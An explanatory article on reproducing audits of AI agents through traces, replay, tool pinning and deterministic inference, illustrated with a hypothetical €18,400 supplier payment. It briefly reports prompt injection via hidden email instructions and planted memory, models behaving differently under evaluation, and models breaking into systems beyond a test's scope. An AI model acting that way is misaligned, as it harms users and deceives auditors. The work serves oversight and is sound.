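# Reproducing audits of AI agents whose memory and information sources change

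## What does an audit of an AI agent have to reproduce?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that it can call tools and keep information between steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle purchases. An audit examines what an agent did or what it tends to do, and is usually done later by someone outside the team that runs it. With most software, an auditor can reproduce a fault by installing the same version and giving it the same input. This is harder with an agent, because its behaviour also depends on notes it has written for itself, documents it fetches and services that other companies run. Any of these may have changed by the time of the audit, and the model may respond differently to identical input. Methods for dealing with these problems come partly from agent research and partly from older fields such as web archiving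 and the debugging of distributed systems.

### The parts of an agent

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is the exact text and other input that the model receives at one step. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine the function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bare model as a stateless text-completion engine, which means that nothing carries over from one call to the next. Continuity comes from the harness, the program around the model that builds its context, carries out its tool calls and stores its memory. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) exclude three things from the harness: the weights, the training data and the environment the agent acts on, such as the code that a coding agent edits.

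Gertler and his co-authors divide the harness into eight components, separating some closely related ones because one can fail while the other works. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach, while permission rules determine which actions within those limits need a person's approval. An agent can stay inside an intact sandbox and still send money that nobody approved. An agent with sound standing instructions can also go wrong because the information it retrieves is out of date.

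The memory store and retrieval sources also matter to an auditor. The memory store consists of files, a database or a searchable index where the agent writes information in one task and can read it back in later ones. Retrieval sources are the documents and web pages that the agent fetches through its tools. Tools are functions that the harness offers to the model by name.

To illustrate the parts, suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent receives an invoice on 2 March for €18,400 from a regular supplier, with a bank account that the manufacturer has never paid before. The agent searches its memory store and finds a note it wrote in February: the supplier has emailed about a change of bank, nobody has confirmed this by phone, check the website. The supplier's web page lists the new account. The agent asks a payment service whether the account number belongs to the supplier, the service replies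 that it does, and the agent pays the invoice.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness whose loop has six phases, which fit the payment well. Initialization sets up the system prompt (the standing instructions) and connects the tools. The harness then builds the context, which by this point holds the instructions, the tool descriptions, the invoice, the February note, the text of the web page and the payment service's reply. It sends all this to the model, which returns text in an agreed format requesting the payment tool with a certain amount and account number. The harness then routes this output. A final answer would go to the user, but this is a tool request, so the harness checks it against the permission rules and passes it to the bank. It collects the bank's confirmation and adds it to the conversation. Last, before the loop starts again, it checks whether the context has outgrown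 a set size and, if so, condenses the older material, which is called compaction.

At no point did the model touch the bank, the web page or the memory store. It received text and returned text.

### The state behind the decision

Three weeks later, the supplier complains that it has not received its money, and an auditor starts work. By then, a routine clean-up has merged the February note into a summary that reads "supplier changed banks, details on website". The web page now shows a different account number, and the provider has withdrawn the model version that generated the payment request.

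*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts an agent's changeable state into four stores: the working context, the session history (the full transcript of one run), persistent memory and the outside environment. The harness rewrites content when moving it between stores. Compaction shortens the context, consolidation merges memories, and a rollback can restore the files without changing the other stores. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, adds lasting state that few people would call memory, such as credentials, permissions and lists of open commitments. The inventory below also includes the model, the harness and third parties.

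| Part | Where it lives | Who controls it | What changes it | Can one normally get an old version back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Provider's servers, or the operator's disks if anyone can download them | Provider or operator | New releases, sometimes under the same name; withdrawal | Downloaded weights: yes, from a copy. Hosted model: only while the provider serves that version |
| Serving state, including cached computation | The machine that runs the model | Provider or operator | Every request; software and hardware updates | Rarely |
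| Harness code, instructions, tool descriptions, permission rules | Operator's code repository or a vendor's product | Operator or vendor; some agents edit their own | Releases, settings, edits during a run | Usually, with version control; edits during a run may leave no old version |
| Context | The harness's working memory, for one model call | Harness | Every step; compaction | Only if the harness saved the exact request |
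| Session history | Operator's or vendor's logs | Operator or vendor | Each step adds to it; a rollback cuts it short | Until the retention period ends |
| Memory store | Files, a database or an index | Operator, with the agent as writer | New notes, merges, deletions | Only with versioning or backups |
| Files and processes the agent works on | Operator's machines | Operator, staff and agent | Any action on them | Files often; running processes only from a saved image |
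| Credentials, approvals, commitments | Vaults, ticket systems, settings | Operator and outside parties | Expiry, revocation, new approvals | The record perhaps; the old authority seldom |
| Documents and web pages | Publisher's servers | Publisher | Edits, removal | Sometimes, from an archive |
| Outside services | The service company's databases | Service company | Every customer's transactions | Almost never; a recorded reply may be all that survives |

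The manufacturer controls about half of this. It can do little about the supplier's website or the provider's schedule for retiring models, so for those parts it has to copy what it needs while the agent is running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a record that only points to the current state of a repository is insufficient, because that state will change before anyone reviews it. A link to the supplier's page and a model's name have the same defect. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built an audit tool called TRACE that logs both the model name it requests and the one the provider reports, since a provider may change the model behind a name.

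Even the complete text of a request can omit something that affects the model's output. The server running a model stores intermediate results from text it has already processed, called the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on seven families of downloadable models in which cached results from an abandoned branch of a conversation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was not in the request. They expect the problem mainly in servers that keep a session's cache after an aborted turn. An auditor of such a system would need to know what was in the cache as well as what the harness sent.

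### Recording, replaying and running again

A boundary is a point where the agent receives something its own code does not determine, such as a model response, a tool result, the time or a random number. A trace is the stored record, in order, of what crossed the boundaries during one run. For the purchasing agent, a good trace contains the February note as the search returned it, the text of the web page, the payment service's reply and every model output.

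With a trace, an auditor can replay the run, which means running the agent's code again with the recorded answers instead of live ones. When the harness calls the model, it gets the answer the model gave on 2 March. In a re-run, by contrast, the model generates a new answer, and the tools may also return new results.

A snapshot is a restorable copy of some or all of the agent's state at one moment. An auditor can use it to start a fork, a separate continuation that leaves the original untouched. With a snapshot from just before the payment, the auditor could start many forks, some with the February note and some without it.

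Authors use these words differently. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) calls any repeated execution under a stated configuration a replay. He distinguishes a live rerun, where the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, where the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or prepared tool responses. The model generates new output in both, so both are re-runs as the term is used here. He also points out that, when responses are prepared, the agent may make a tool call that it did not make the first time. If the purchasing agent searches a company register for the supplier only in the second run, the trace contains no response to return, and the auditor needs a rule for such calls.

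### Four claims about one payment

An audit report on the payment could make any of these claims:

- The log shows that the agent received these inputs and made this payment.
- The recorded run replays: given the trace, the harness sends the same payment request again.
- In the state it was in on 2 March, the agent tends to pay such an invoice.
- The agent as it stands today would pay it.

The claim about the log holds as long as the harness kept the actual contents of what the agent received and nobody has altered them since.

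A successful replay is some evidence that the record is complete. If the same recorded answers lead the harness to build a different context, or to reach the permission check with a different amount, either the trace is missing something or the auditor has the wrong version of the code. A replay never calls the model, so it still works after the model has been withdrawn, but it cannot show what else the model might have done.

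To say that the agent tends to pay, the auditor needs to estimate how often it pays. That takes many re-runs from the restored state, with the note in its original wording, the page as it stood and the old model. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same recorded decision all three times on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. The 84% may overstate the model's consistency, because the test software filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not find a decision in the output. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but one of them also called the tool for alerting a human. Similarly, two runs that both end in payment may differ in whether the agent checked the account first, which an auditor would care about.

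A rate also depends on the conditions of the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results considerably. Re-running the purchasing agent in a test environment could therefore make it look more careless than it was in real use.

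Whether today's agent would pay is a separate question, which the auditor can test without any records from March. Today's agent reads the summary, which no longer mentions that nobody had phoned the supplier. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can drop the one detail a later action needs. The agent may now be more willing to pay than it was in March, or the replacement model may be more careful. The auditor cannot tell which from the March result. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested whether models act on hostile instructions planted in their memory, and found that GPT-5.5 did so when asked only for a draft, whereas GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-sol did so once asked to send. It concludes that test results for one version do not predict how its predecessor or successor will behave. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) recommends new safety tests whenever the model,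 instructions, tools or control logic change.

An audit can be right about what an agent did and wrong about what it usually does. If the restored March agent pays in only one of fifty re-runs, the original payment was a rare lapse, even though the €18,400 still left the account.

An event finding is a conclusion about what happened in one run, and why. The log and the replay support event findings. A tendency finding is a conclusion about how often an agent in a given state behaves in some way. The claims about the March agent and today's agent are both tendency findings, about two different states.

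A log alone cannot establish the "why" in an event finding. The trace shows that the February note was in the context when the model requested the payment, but the model might have requested it without the note. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards does not settle this either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes inventing a rationale in retrospect from re-evaluating the decision on its recorded inputs. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe a real case with a similar gap. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. From the public information, Ezell and his co-authors could not tell whether the agent had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it and complied anyway. They list what an investigator would need, including the intermediate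 prompts, the model's reasoning and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

### Why the weights settle neither

Even if the provider eventually hands over the withdrawn model's weights, the auditor still needs the trace to support a finding about an event such as the payment. Using a model does not change its weights, so they contain no record of the payment, and many other companies' agents may have run on the same weights.

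The weights alone do not determine how the agent tends to behave either, because its behavior also depends on its input, which the harness and the stored state determine. Gertler and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on a benchmark of 50 mobile programming tasks. The ratio is unreliable because those scores represent only about one task and six tasks, but they also cite GPT-4 going from 2.7% to 28.3% on a different coding benchmark with a better harness. The harness affects safety too. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing it could alter the success rate of attacks on the same model more than fourfold. Gertler and colleagues also relay a preliminary OpenAI result that the measured propensity of its models to break into systems outside a test's scope could fall more than 100-fold under the harness and system prompt used in production, compared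 with the research set-up. That figure comes from one evaluation and would not carry over to others.

A small change in memory can change an agent's answers. Hagar kept the questions and search results fixed and added one sentence to the agent's memory, saying that the user likes to read a certain publisher. That publisher then appeared among the first three cited sources in 33 to 39 more answers per hundred, averaged over six models. The purchasing agent's memory lost a more important sentence, about the phone call nobody had made. An auditor who had the weights but only the merged summary would be testing a different agent from the one that made the payment. Even with a good trace, nobody can re-run the March payment without the weights or a provider willing to serve the old version again.

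## How are tool calls recorded and replayed?

To replay the payment of 2 March, an auditor needs every response the harness received that day and a way to return each one at the right moment. Today's agent recorders use ideas from two methods that programmers developed for ordinary software years before agents existed, the record-and-replay debugger and the HTTP cassette.

### From debuggers to cassettes

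The debugger rr, which began at Mozilla, records a running Linux program and plays it back exactly. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that processors are mostly deterministic, meaning they do the same thing given the same inputs, so rr only has to record what enters the program from outside. These inputs arrive through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to, for example, read a file or receive data from the network. rr stores the result of each system call and the exact point at which any interruption arrived. During replay, it halts the program at each system call, skips the call and writes the recorded result into memory. The replayed program opens no files and sends no data, but its memory matches the original. On important workloads such as Firefox's test suite, the slowdown was less than a factor of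 two.

Replaying recorded system calls is useful for finding a fault in a program that stays the same. It is less useful when the program is being changed, since even a small edit can alter the sequence of calls. Web programmers record at a coarser level. They save HTTP requests, the messages that programs send to web servers, along with the response to each, in a file called a cassette. The test suite then runs against this file instead of the real server. *Matching on Body*, part of the documentation for the Ruby testing library VCR, includes a 2011 example of two requests to the same address with different contents and different responses. A test that matched requests by address alone could receive the wrong response.

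Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a tool that applies the cassette to agents. It sits between the agent and the model provider, saves each exchange to a readable text file, and later answers the agent from that file within milliseconds.

### The algorithm

Most agent recorders follow some version of this procedure:

1. **Intercept.** The recorder places its own code at each boundary, so that every model call, tool call and reading of the clock passes through it.
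2. **Store.** It saves the request, the response or error, the position in the run, and the versions of the model and tool. It should save the request before sending it, because a crash could otherwise leave a payment with no record at all.
3. **Match.** For replay, the harness starts again from the same initial state. Whenever it makes a request, the recorder looks for the corresponding record.
4. **Serve.** The recorder returns the stored response without making the call.
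5. **Stop on a mismatch.** If no record corresponds, the replay ends and reports the first request that differed. It also reports any records left unused at the end.

Suppose the harness code is deterministic except at the boundaries and starts in the recorded state. Its first request then matches the recorded one, and the recorder returns the recorded answer. This puts the harness in the same state as in the original run, so its second request also matches, and so on to the end. A mismatch therefore means that the code or starting state is different, or that some input bypassed the recorder.

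Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, formalises the matching step as a function, K(s), which computes a label called a request key from each request. To replay a request, the system computes its key and returns the response stored under it. The paper proves that replay is deterministic within its model of an agent. Its tool, agrepl, intercepts traffic at a network proxy and blocks all outbound connections during replay. In 250 replays across five workloads, fidelity was 1.0 and the median time per step fell by 98.3%.

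The time saving is expected because a local file replaces a remote model. The perfect fidelity is good evidence that the lookup is stable, but the 250 replays covered only five workloads. An agent that reads the clock or a local database could still diverge from its recorded run.

### Where to intercept

A recorder can run in the agent's functions, at a network proxy or at the operating system level. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a testing tool of the same name that records in the functions. A developer adds a one-line annotation to each function that calls a model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. The record then shows meaningful operations, such as the function `pay` with an amount and an account number. However, a call without an annotation runs live during replay and isn't checked.

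Gaps in the record are hard to notice from the agent's behaviour. In *Pollard*, Syed and Silaghi (2026) used a separate proxy to count the calls that their recorder should have captured. When they wrapped only the model calls, the record lacked all 120 tool events, and when they wrapped only the tools, it lacked all 240 model events. The agents' results did not change. An independent count like this is an easy test for an auditor to request.

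A network proxy needs no changes to the agent's code and works with any programming language. Most traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt and re-encrypt it. To allow this, Taiwrash's *agrepl* lists automatic installation of a root certificate, which makes the agent's programs trust the proxy. The proxy records only what crosses the network. If the purchasing agent keeps its notes in a local file, the proxy does not record the memory search that returned the February note. It records the note only as part of the next request to the model.

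Proxies also record every HTTP request separately, and one call in the agent's code may produce several because of retries or redirects. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on an open-source agent recorder, notes that capsules (the tool's run records) from older releases contain a doubled count of model calls for this reason. Newer releases give all the requests behind one call a shared identifier. An auditor counting payments would also want to know which requests belong to the same call, since a retry and a second decision to pay can look alike in network traffic.

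The operating system offers the widest view of what a process did. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), an agent runs a malicious script. The agent's own record contains one successful tool call, whereas the system-level log contains the commands that the script executed. But the meaning of a network request is hard to recover at this level. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. rr partly avoids this difficulty because it reproduces the program's memory, where an investigator can find the decrypted text with a debugger. But rr cannot run the harness with a changed permission rule during replay.

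For the payment, the best arrangement is probably to record calls inside the functions for replay and keep a system-level log to catch anything the functions miss. The transcripts that agent products already save are a poor substitute. Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) describes a viewer for a coding agent's local files, and acknowledges that these files do not contain every exact request, system instruction or retry. The viewer displays the session but does not rerun the agent's code.

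### Matching a request to its record

A natural key is a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that in practice differs whenever the input differs. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents an agent runtime called ActiveGraph. Its key for a model call covers the whole request, including the model's name and the tool definitions, and its key for a tool call covers the tool's name and arguments.

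Repeated calls make this harder. Suppose the purchasing agent checks the new account, gets the reply "unknown", waits a minute and checks again, and the service now confirms the account. The two requests are identical, so a key made only from the name and arguments cannot tell them apart. Syed and Silaghi add the history of the call:

key = H(parent, kind, attempt, input)

Here H is the hash function, *parent* is the key of the preceding step, *kind* distinguishes a model call from a tool call, and *attempt* counts retries. In the paper's tests, a cache that used only the arguments as its key matched calls to results from a different history 930 times. With the full key, strict replay made no live calls in 155 observations.

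Because each key contains the one before it, a change at an early step changes every later key, and the rest of the trace can no longer match. This suits an auditor reproducing an event, who wants to know about the first departure from the record, but is inconvenient for a developer who changes one function and wants to keep using the recorded answers around it. Chronicle matches calls more loosely. The third time the agent calls a given function, it receives the third recorded answer for that function. Chronicle therefore detects an extra or missing call, but not a reordering that leaves each function's count the same. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) takes a middle course by checking both the position and the content of a call before returning the recorded answer.

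Some parts of a request change on every run but are irrelevant to matching it with a recorded one. OpenAI's service gives each tool call a random identifier, which later requests repeat, so Docker's tool normalises these identifiers before matching. NSHipster, a site for Swift programmers, describes a library that lets users ignore the query part of a web address when it contains timestamps or page cursors. Ignoring the whole query is risky in an audit, although it is convenient in a test. If the query contains the account number, a request about a different account would match the old record and get the old response. It is safer to list the exact fields to ignore and compare everything else.

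Even with careful normalisation, some runs don't replay exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 80 of 111 recorded coding runs replayed exactly under normalisation rules fixed in advance. In the other 31, commands printed things like random tokens or items in an unstable order, and the median first mismatch came at step 26. The researchers dropped those runs rather than patch them, reasoning that continuing from a different state would measure a different history.

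### Clocks, streams, parallel calls and errors

If a harness puts today's date into the context, it will build a different request when an auditor replays a March run in April. ActiveGraph therefore requires its agents' code to get times, random numbers and new identifiers from the runtime, which can return the recorded values, but it doesn't enforce this when the agent first runs. Code that reads the clock directly will still pass a permissive replay, in which ActiveGraph makes new calls for requests it cannot match. The same code will fail a strict replay, which identifies the first event that differs.

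Model providers often stream an answer, sending it in pieces as the model generates it. Chronicle stores only the assembled answer. That is enough for a harness that waits for the full answer, but a harness that starts work on a partial answer, or lets the user cancel halfway, needs the pieces and their order. A recorder can also disturb a stream. One of NovaFabric's hooks used to read the entire response to measure its size, so the agent received nothing until the stream finished.

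When an agent makes calls in parallel, the replay must match each recorded answer to the right request. If the agent checks the supplier's old and new accounts at the same time, and the calls happen in the opposite order during replay, numbering them by occurrence would swap the answers. rr avoids this problem by running one thread at a time, which greatly slows programs that do a lot in parallel. *AgentReplay* (2026), which replays agent runs to benchmark model servers, takes the dependencies between calls from the agent's runtime rather than guessing them from timestamps, because one call can follow another by chance without needing its result. Chronicle does not yet capture concurrent tool calls.

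The trace should also include errors. If the account check timed out on 2 March and the harness skipped it, a replay that returned a successful result would hide the timeout. NovaFabric raises recorded errors from the model providers' software libraries again during replay, but Chronicle does not yet do so for the functions it stubs. The hardest case is a call whose outcome nobody recorded. Syed and Silaghi warn that if a tool finishes but the database fails before saving the result, their system cannot determine whether repeating the action would be acceptable. If the action was a payment, the auditor has to ask the bank whether it went through.

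The recorder may also fail. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent keep running when recording fails and counts the records it drops. Operators will usually prefer this to halting their business, but the auditor should check the count before treating a trace as complete.

### Secrets in the record

A good trace contains whatever the agent received, including passwords and personal data. Docker's tool removes the headers that carry access keys, but a key can also appear in the body of a request if the agent read a file containing it and passed that file to the model. Docker's claim that the resulting files are safe to commit to version control is therefore too confident for agents. Pattern-based scanning catches some of these keys, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists private keys in a common format, bearer tokens, passwords and connection strings among the secrets that NovaFabric's scanner does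 not recognise.

Removing too much from a recording makes replay impossible. By default, NovaFabric keeps only hashes of the results of certain tools, and a hash can't replace a bank's reply when the harness needs one. One remedy is to replace each secret with a consistent placeholder and apply the same replacement to live requests before matching them to the recording. Where the harness needs the actual value, for example to compare two account numbers, the operator has to store it with restricted access.

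### Running part of the payment live

Chronicle stores records called envelopes, each containing the input and output of one boundary crossing, along with details such as the model version and sampling settings. An envelope does not include what happened inside the function. It is also not a snapshot of every external system, according to the notes on a talk about Chronicle at AI Engineer (2026).

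In a full replay, every crossing returns its envelope. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some crossings to run live with new code while the rest still come from the record. Suppose the manufacturer has added a rule that its payment function must refuse any new account until a person has logged a phone call to the supplier. The last five crossings of the March run would look like this, with the number in brackets counting calls to the same function:

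| Crossing | Request | Response on 2 March | Full replay | Cut-point replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model[3] | Context with the February note and the web page | Check the new account | From the record | From the record |
| check_account[1] | Supplier's name, new account number | The account belongs to the supplier | From the record | From the record |
| model[4] | Context with that reply | Pay €18,400 to the new account | From the record | From the record |
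| pay[1] | €18,400, new account number | Bank's confirmation | From the record | Live, with the new rule, in a sandbox |
| model[5] | Context with the result of the payment | Report that the invoice is paid | From the record | Live, if the test goes this far |

For the account check, the harness receives the reply from 2 March instead of contacting the payment service, even if the service would answer differently today. The payment function runs, but it is connected to an imitation bank with no access to real money. With the old code, the imitation bank receives an order for €18,400, so the test fails. With the new code, the function finds no logged call and refuses the payment, so the test passes.

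After the refusal, the recorded answer at model[5] no longer fits because it describes a payment that did not happen. The test can end there, or a model can generate a new answer, which makes that step a re-run.

Chawla and Koul tested this method on six small incidents, including a refund that used an order number as its amount and a payout to a substituted account. In another incident, a tool read a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when the request was for about $1,000. In all six, the cut-point test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the corrected code and a harmless edit. Full stubbing, where every function returns its recorded answer, failed on all three versions because it returned the faulty tool's recorded result regardless of what the new code contained.

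They also made 192 mutants, which are copies of the corrected tools with one small deliberate change each, such as "greater than" replaced by "greater than or equal to". A test kills a mutant if its verdict on the mutant differs from its verdict on the corrected tool. Cut-point tests killed 51 mutants and full stubbing killed none. No test built from those recordings could have killed 110 of the 141 survivors, because their changes made no difference on the recorded input. The other 31 changed only details such as a status label. The cut-point tests therefore killed 51 of the 82 mutants that behaved differently on the recorded input, and none of the survivors let the recorded unsafe action through.

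The comparison with full stubbing is partly decided by definition, because a test that never runs a tool cannot find faults in it. The benchmark also replaces the model with a deterministic stand-in, so 20 repetitions without divergence show that the replay machinery works, but not how well replay works with a real provider. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this, and also that they wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together.

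### What full replay tests

A full replay of the payment reruns the code between the boundaries, so an auditor can check whether the harness put the February note into the context, read the model's output correctly and applied the permission rules to the right amount. This is useful because an ordinary bug in any of these steps could have caused the payment.

A replay never calls the model, so a thousand successful replays still provide only one observation of its behaviour. A fresh call might produce a different answer because of how models generate text and how providers serve them.

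Loose matching can obscure this. If an auditor adds "always phone the supplier" to the standing instructions and the recorder matches only by position, the harness will receive the old request to pay. This doesn't show that the instruction had no effect, because no model read it. Docker suggests recording one session with an expensive model and then running a hundred versions of the agent's configuration against that recording. Doing so can show whether the configurations load and the surrounding code works, but not how the model would respond to any of them. Docker advises making a new recording when the instructions change significantly.

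### Keeping a replay away from the bank

If a replay takes the model's answers from the record but lets the tools run, a recorded request to pay triggers a new payment. This can happen with software that people describe as offline. An earlier paper on Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tool, *NovaFabric* (2026), explains that the tool's default replay mode made no model calls but sent tool calls to the live environment if the permission settings allowed it. With this design and careless settings, the auditor would pay the €18,400 a second time. A repeated email is just as hard to take back, and the recipient might learn about the investigation from it.

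The later release can serve recorded tool results, and it classifies any tool call that it cannot serve by the harm a repeat might do. The classes include reading, changing data and acting on the outside world, and each needs its own permission from the operator. NovaFabric treats every unserved call to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server as unknown, which also needs a separate permission. MCP is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools offered by other software. By default, the replay stops at any divergence.

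These classes work only if someone has labelled the tools correctly, and NovaFabric reports network connections during replay but doesn't block them. It is safer to block the network from outside the agent's process, as agrepl does by isolating the replay, and to withhold the real bank credentials. If the test needs a live tool, the tool should act on a sandbox. Khatchadourian would also reset the simulated state between attempts, since otherwise the invoice might already be paid when the second run starts.

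*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) allows a test to replay a person's recorded decision, but warns against inferring responses that the person never gave. For example, the March trace includes a manager's approval of €18,400 for one account, which does not authorise a payment to another account in a changed run.

### Pinning the tools

A tool can change while its name stays the same. An MCP server gives the harness a list of tools with their descriptions and the arguments they accept, and the harness passes this text to the model. If the payment service changes a tool's description from "checks whether an account exists" to "checks whether an account belongs to the named supplier", the model may rely more heavily on the tool's answer, even though the name and arguments are the same. An auditor therefore needs the list the model received on 2 March.

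Syed and Silaghi's system registers each tool with its name, version, argument format and declared side effects, and computes a hash of the whole specification. The hash covers the tool's description, so it changes when the wording changes, even if the same arguments remain valid. A second hash covers the full set of tools, and the operator can attach it to the run. During replay, the harness uses the saved set instead of requesting the current list from the MCP server. ActiveGraph's request keys provide some of the same protection, because changing a tool definition changes the key of the next model call.

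A tool's behavior can change even when its specification stays the same. For example, the company behind the payment service can rewrite its matching rules without changing the description. If the manufacturer runs the server itself, it can save the program, settings and data with the trace and restart that version later. If another company runs the server, the manufacturer can record the address, the version the server reported and the exact reply. Full replay needs only that reply, but a live call will reach whatever version the company runs now.

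The same applies to the model's endpoint, the address and version name the harness uses to reach it. Syed and Silaghi recommend treating a provider's model names as dependencies that expire. In two of their trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the provider accepted a request to count the input tokens, then reported the model unavailable when asked to generate an answer.

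## Why does a model answer the same input differently, and can that be prevented?

When an auditor re-runs the March payment, the model's answer may differ from the recorded one because the software picks words at random, the computer's arithmetic rounds differently, or the provider has changed the model or its settings. Auditors can switch off this randomness and, if they control the servers, remove most of the rounding differences. They usually can't control the provider's changes.

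### Sampling

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). An operator who wants to keep the randomness can instead fix the seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, so that the software repeats the same draws.

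Testers often set the temperature to 0, but this can change how well an agent works. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on a benchmark of 500 software problems. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If the purchasing agent ran at temperature 1 in March, re-runs at temperature 0 would measure how a differently configured agent tends to behave.

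### Why the order of addition matters

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but it often doesn't, because computers round their results and so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and it loses the second 4 the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

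*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a result in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway between 1 and 1.0078 and so rounds up. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each sum rounds back down. In a 32-bit format, both orders gave the same result.

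A rounding difference this small can change which token the model picks when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one pair of greedy runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the runs continued with different words.

### Why a busy server gives different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues against the common explanation that the text a language model generates varies because the many parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one chip gives results that agree to the last bit.

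The variation comes from the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The server's load affects the batch size, and the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20 and then add the five results. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.

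The server would produce identical output if given an identical batch. But the manufacturer can't know which other customers sent requests when its agent decided to pay, so the variation looks random to the manufacturer.

A model server is batch-invariant if a request's output does not depend on the other requests in its batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums, so that each operation always adds numbers in the same order. It then asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. With the ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".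 With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

### The cost of the fix and its adoption

In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. The slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where a single request for deterministic output forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It suggests this slowdown may be why operators used deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification.

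Both leading open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have such a mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page still labels the feature beta, and operators have to turn it on. An older vLLM page listed Nvidia chips of the H100 generation or later as a requirement, but the current page also includes the previous Nvidia generation and some AMD and Intel chips.

Newer designs slow the server less. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape, so it can keep many of the fast kernels. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that serving software also chooses between kernels according to the batch. Their system fixes the few values that affect this choice. In tests with two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Lost speed is therefore becoming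 a weaker reason to refuse an auditor a deterministic server.

Batch invariance applies only within one installation. Xin and colleagues guarantee matching output only when the model, hardware arrangement, software and fixed values are the same. Yuan and colleagues ran small models in 12 configurations that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. Under greedy decoding in bfloat16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary. Du and Khan (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that, even on a single machine, switching between two 16-bit formats changed the output for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

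Even a server in deterministic mode can give different outputs for the same input when it uses random sampling. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode with fixed seeds and found that a request's output still changed if another request in its batch used a different sampling method. An auditor should therefore test the server with batches that mix sampling methods before relying on its repeatability.

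### How a small difference grows

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so once two runs differ by one word, they continue from slightly different inputs. If the model is running an agent, the difference can also change which tool the agent calls and what information it gets back.

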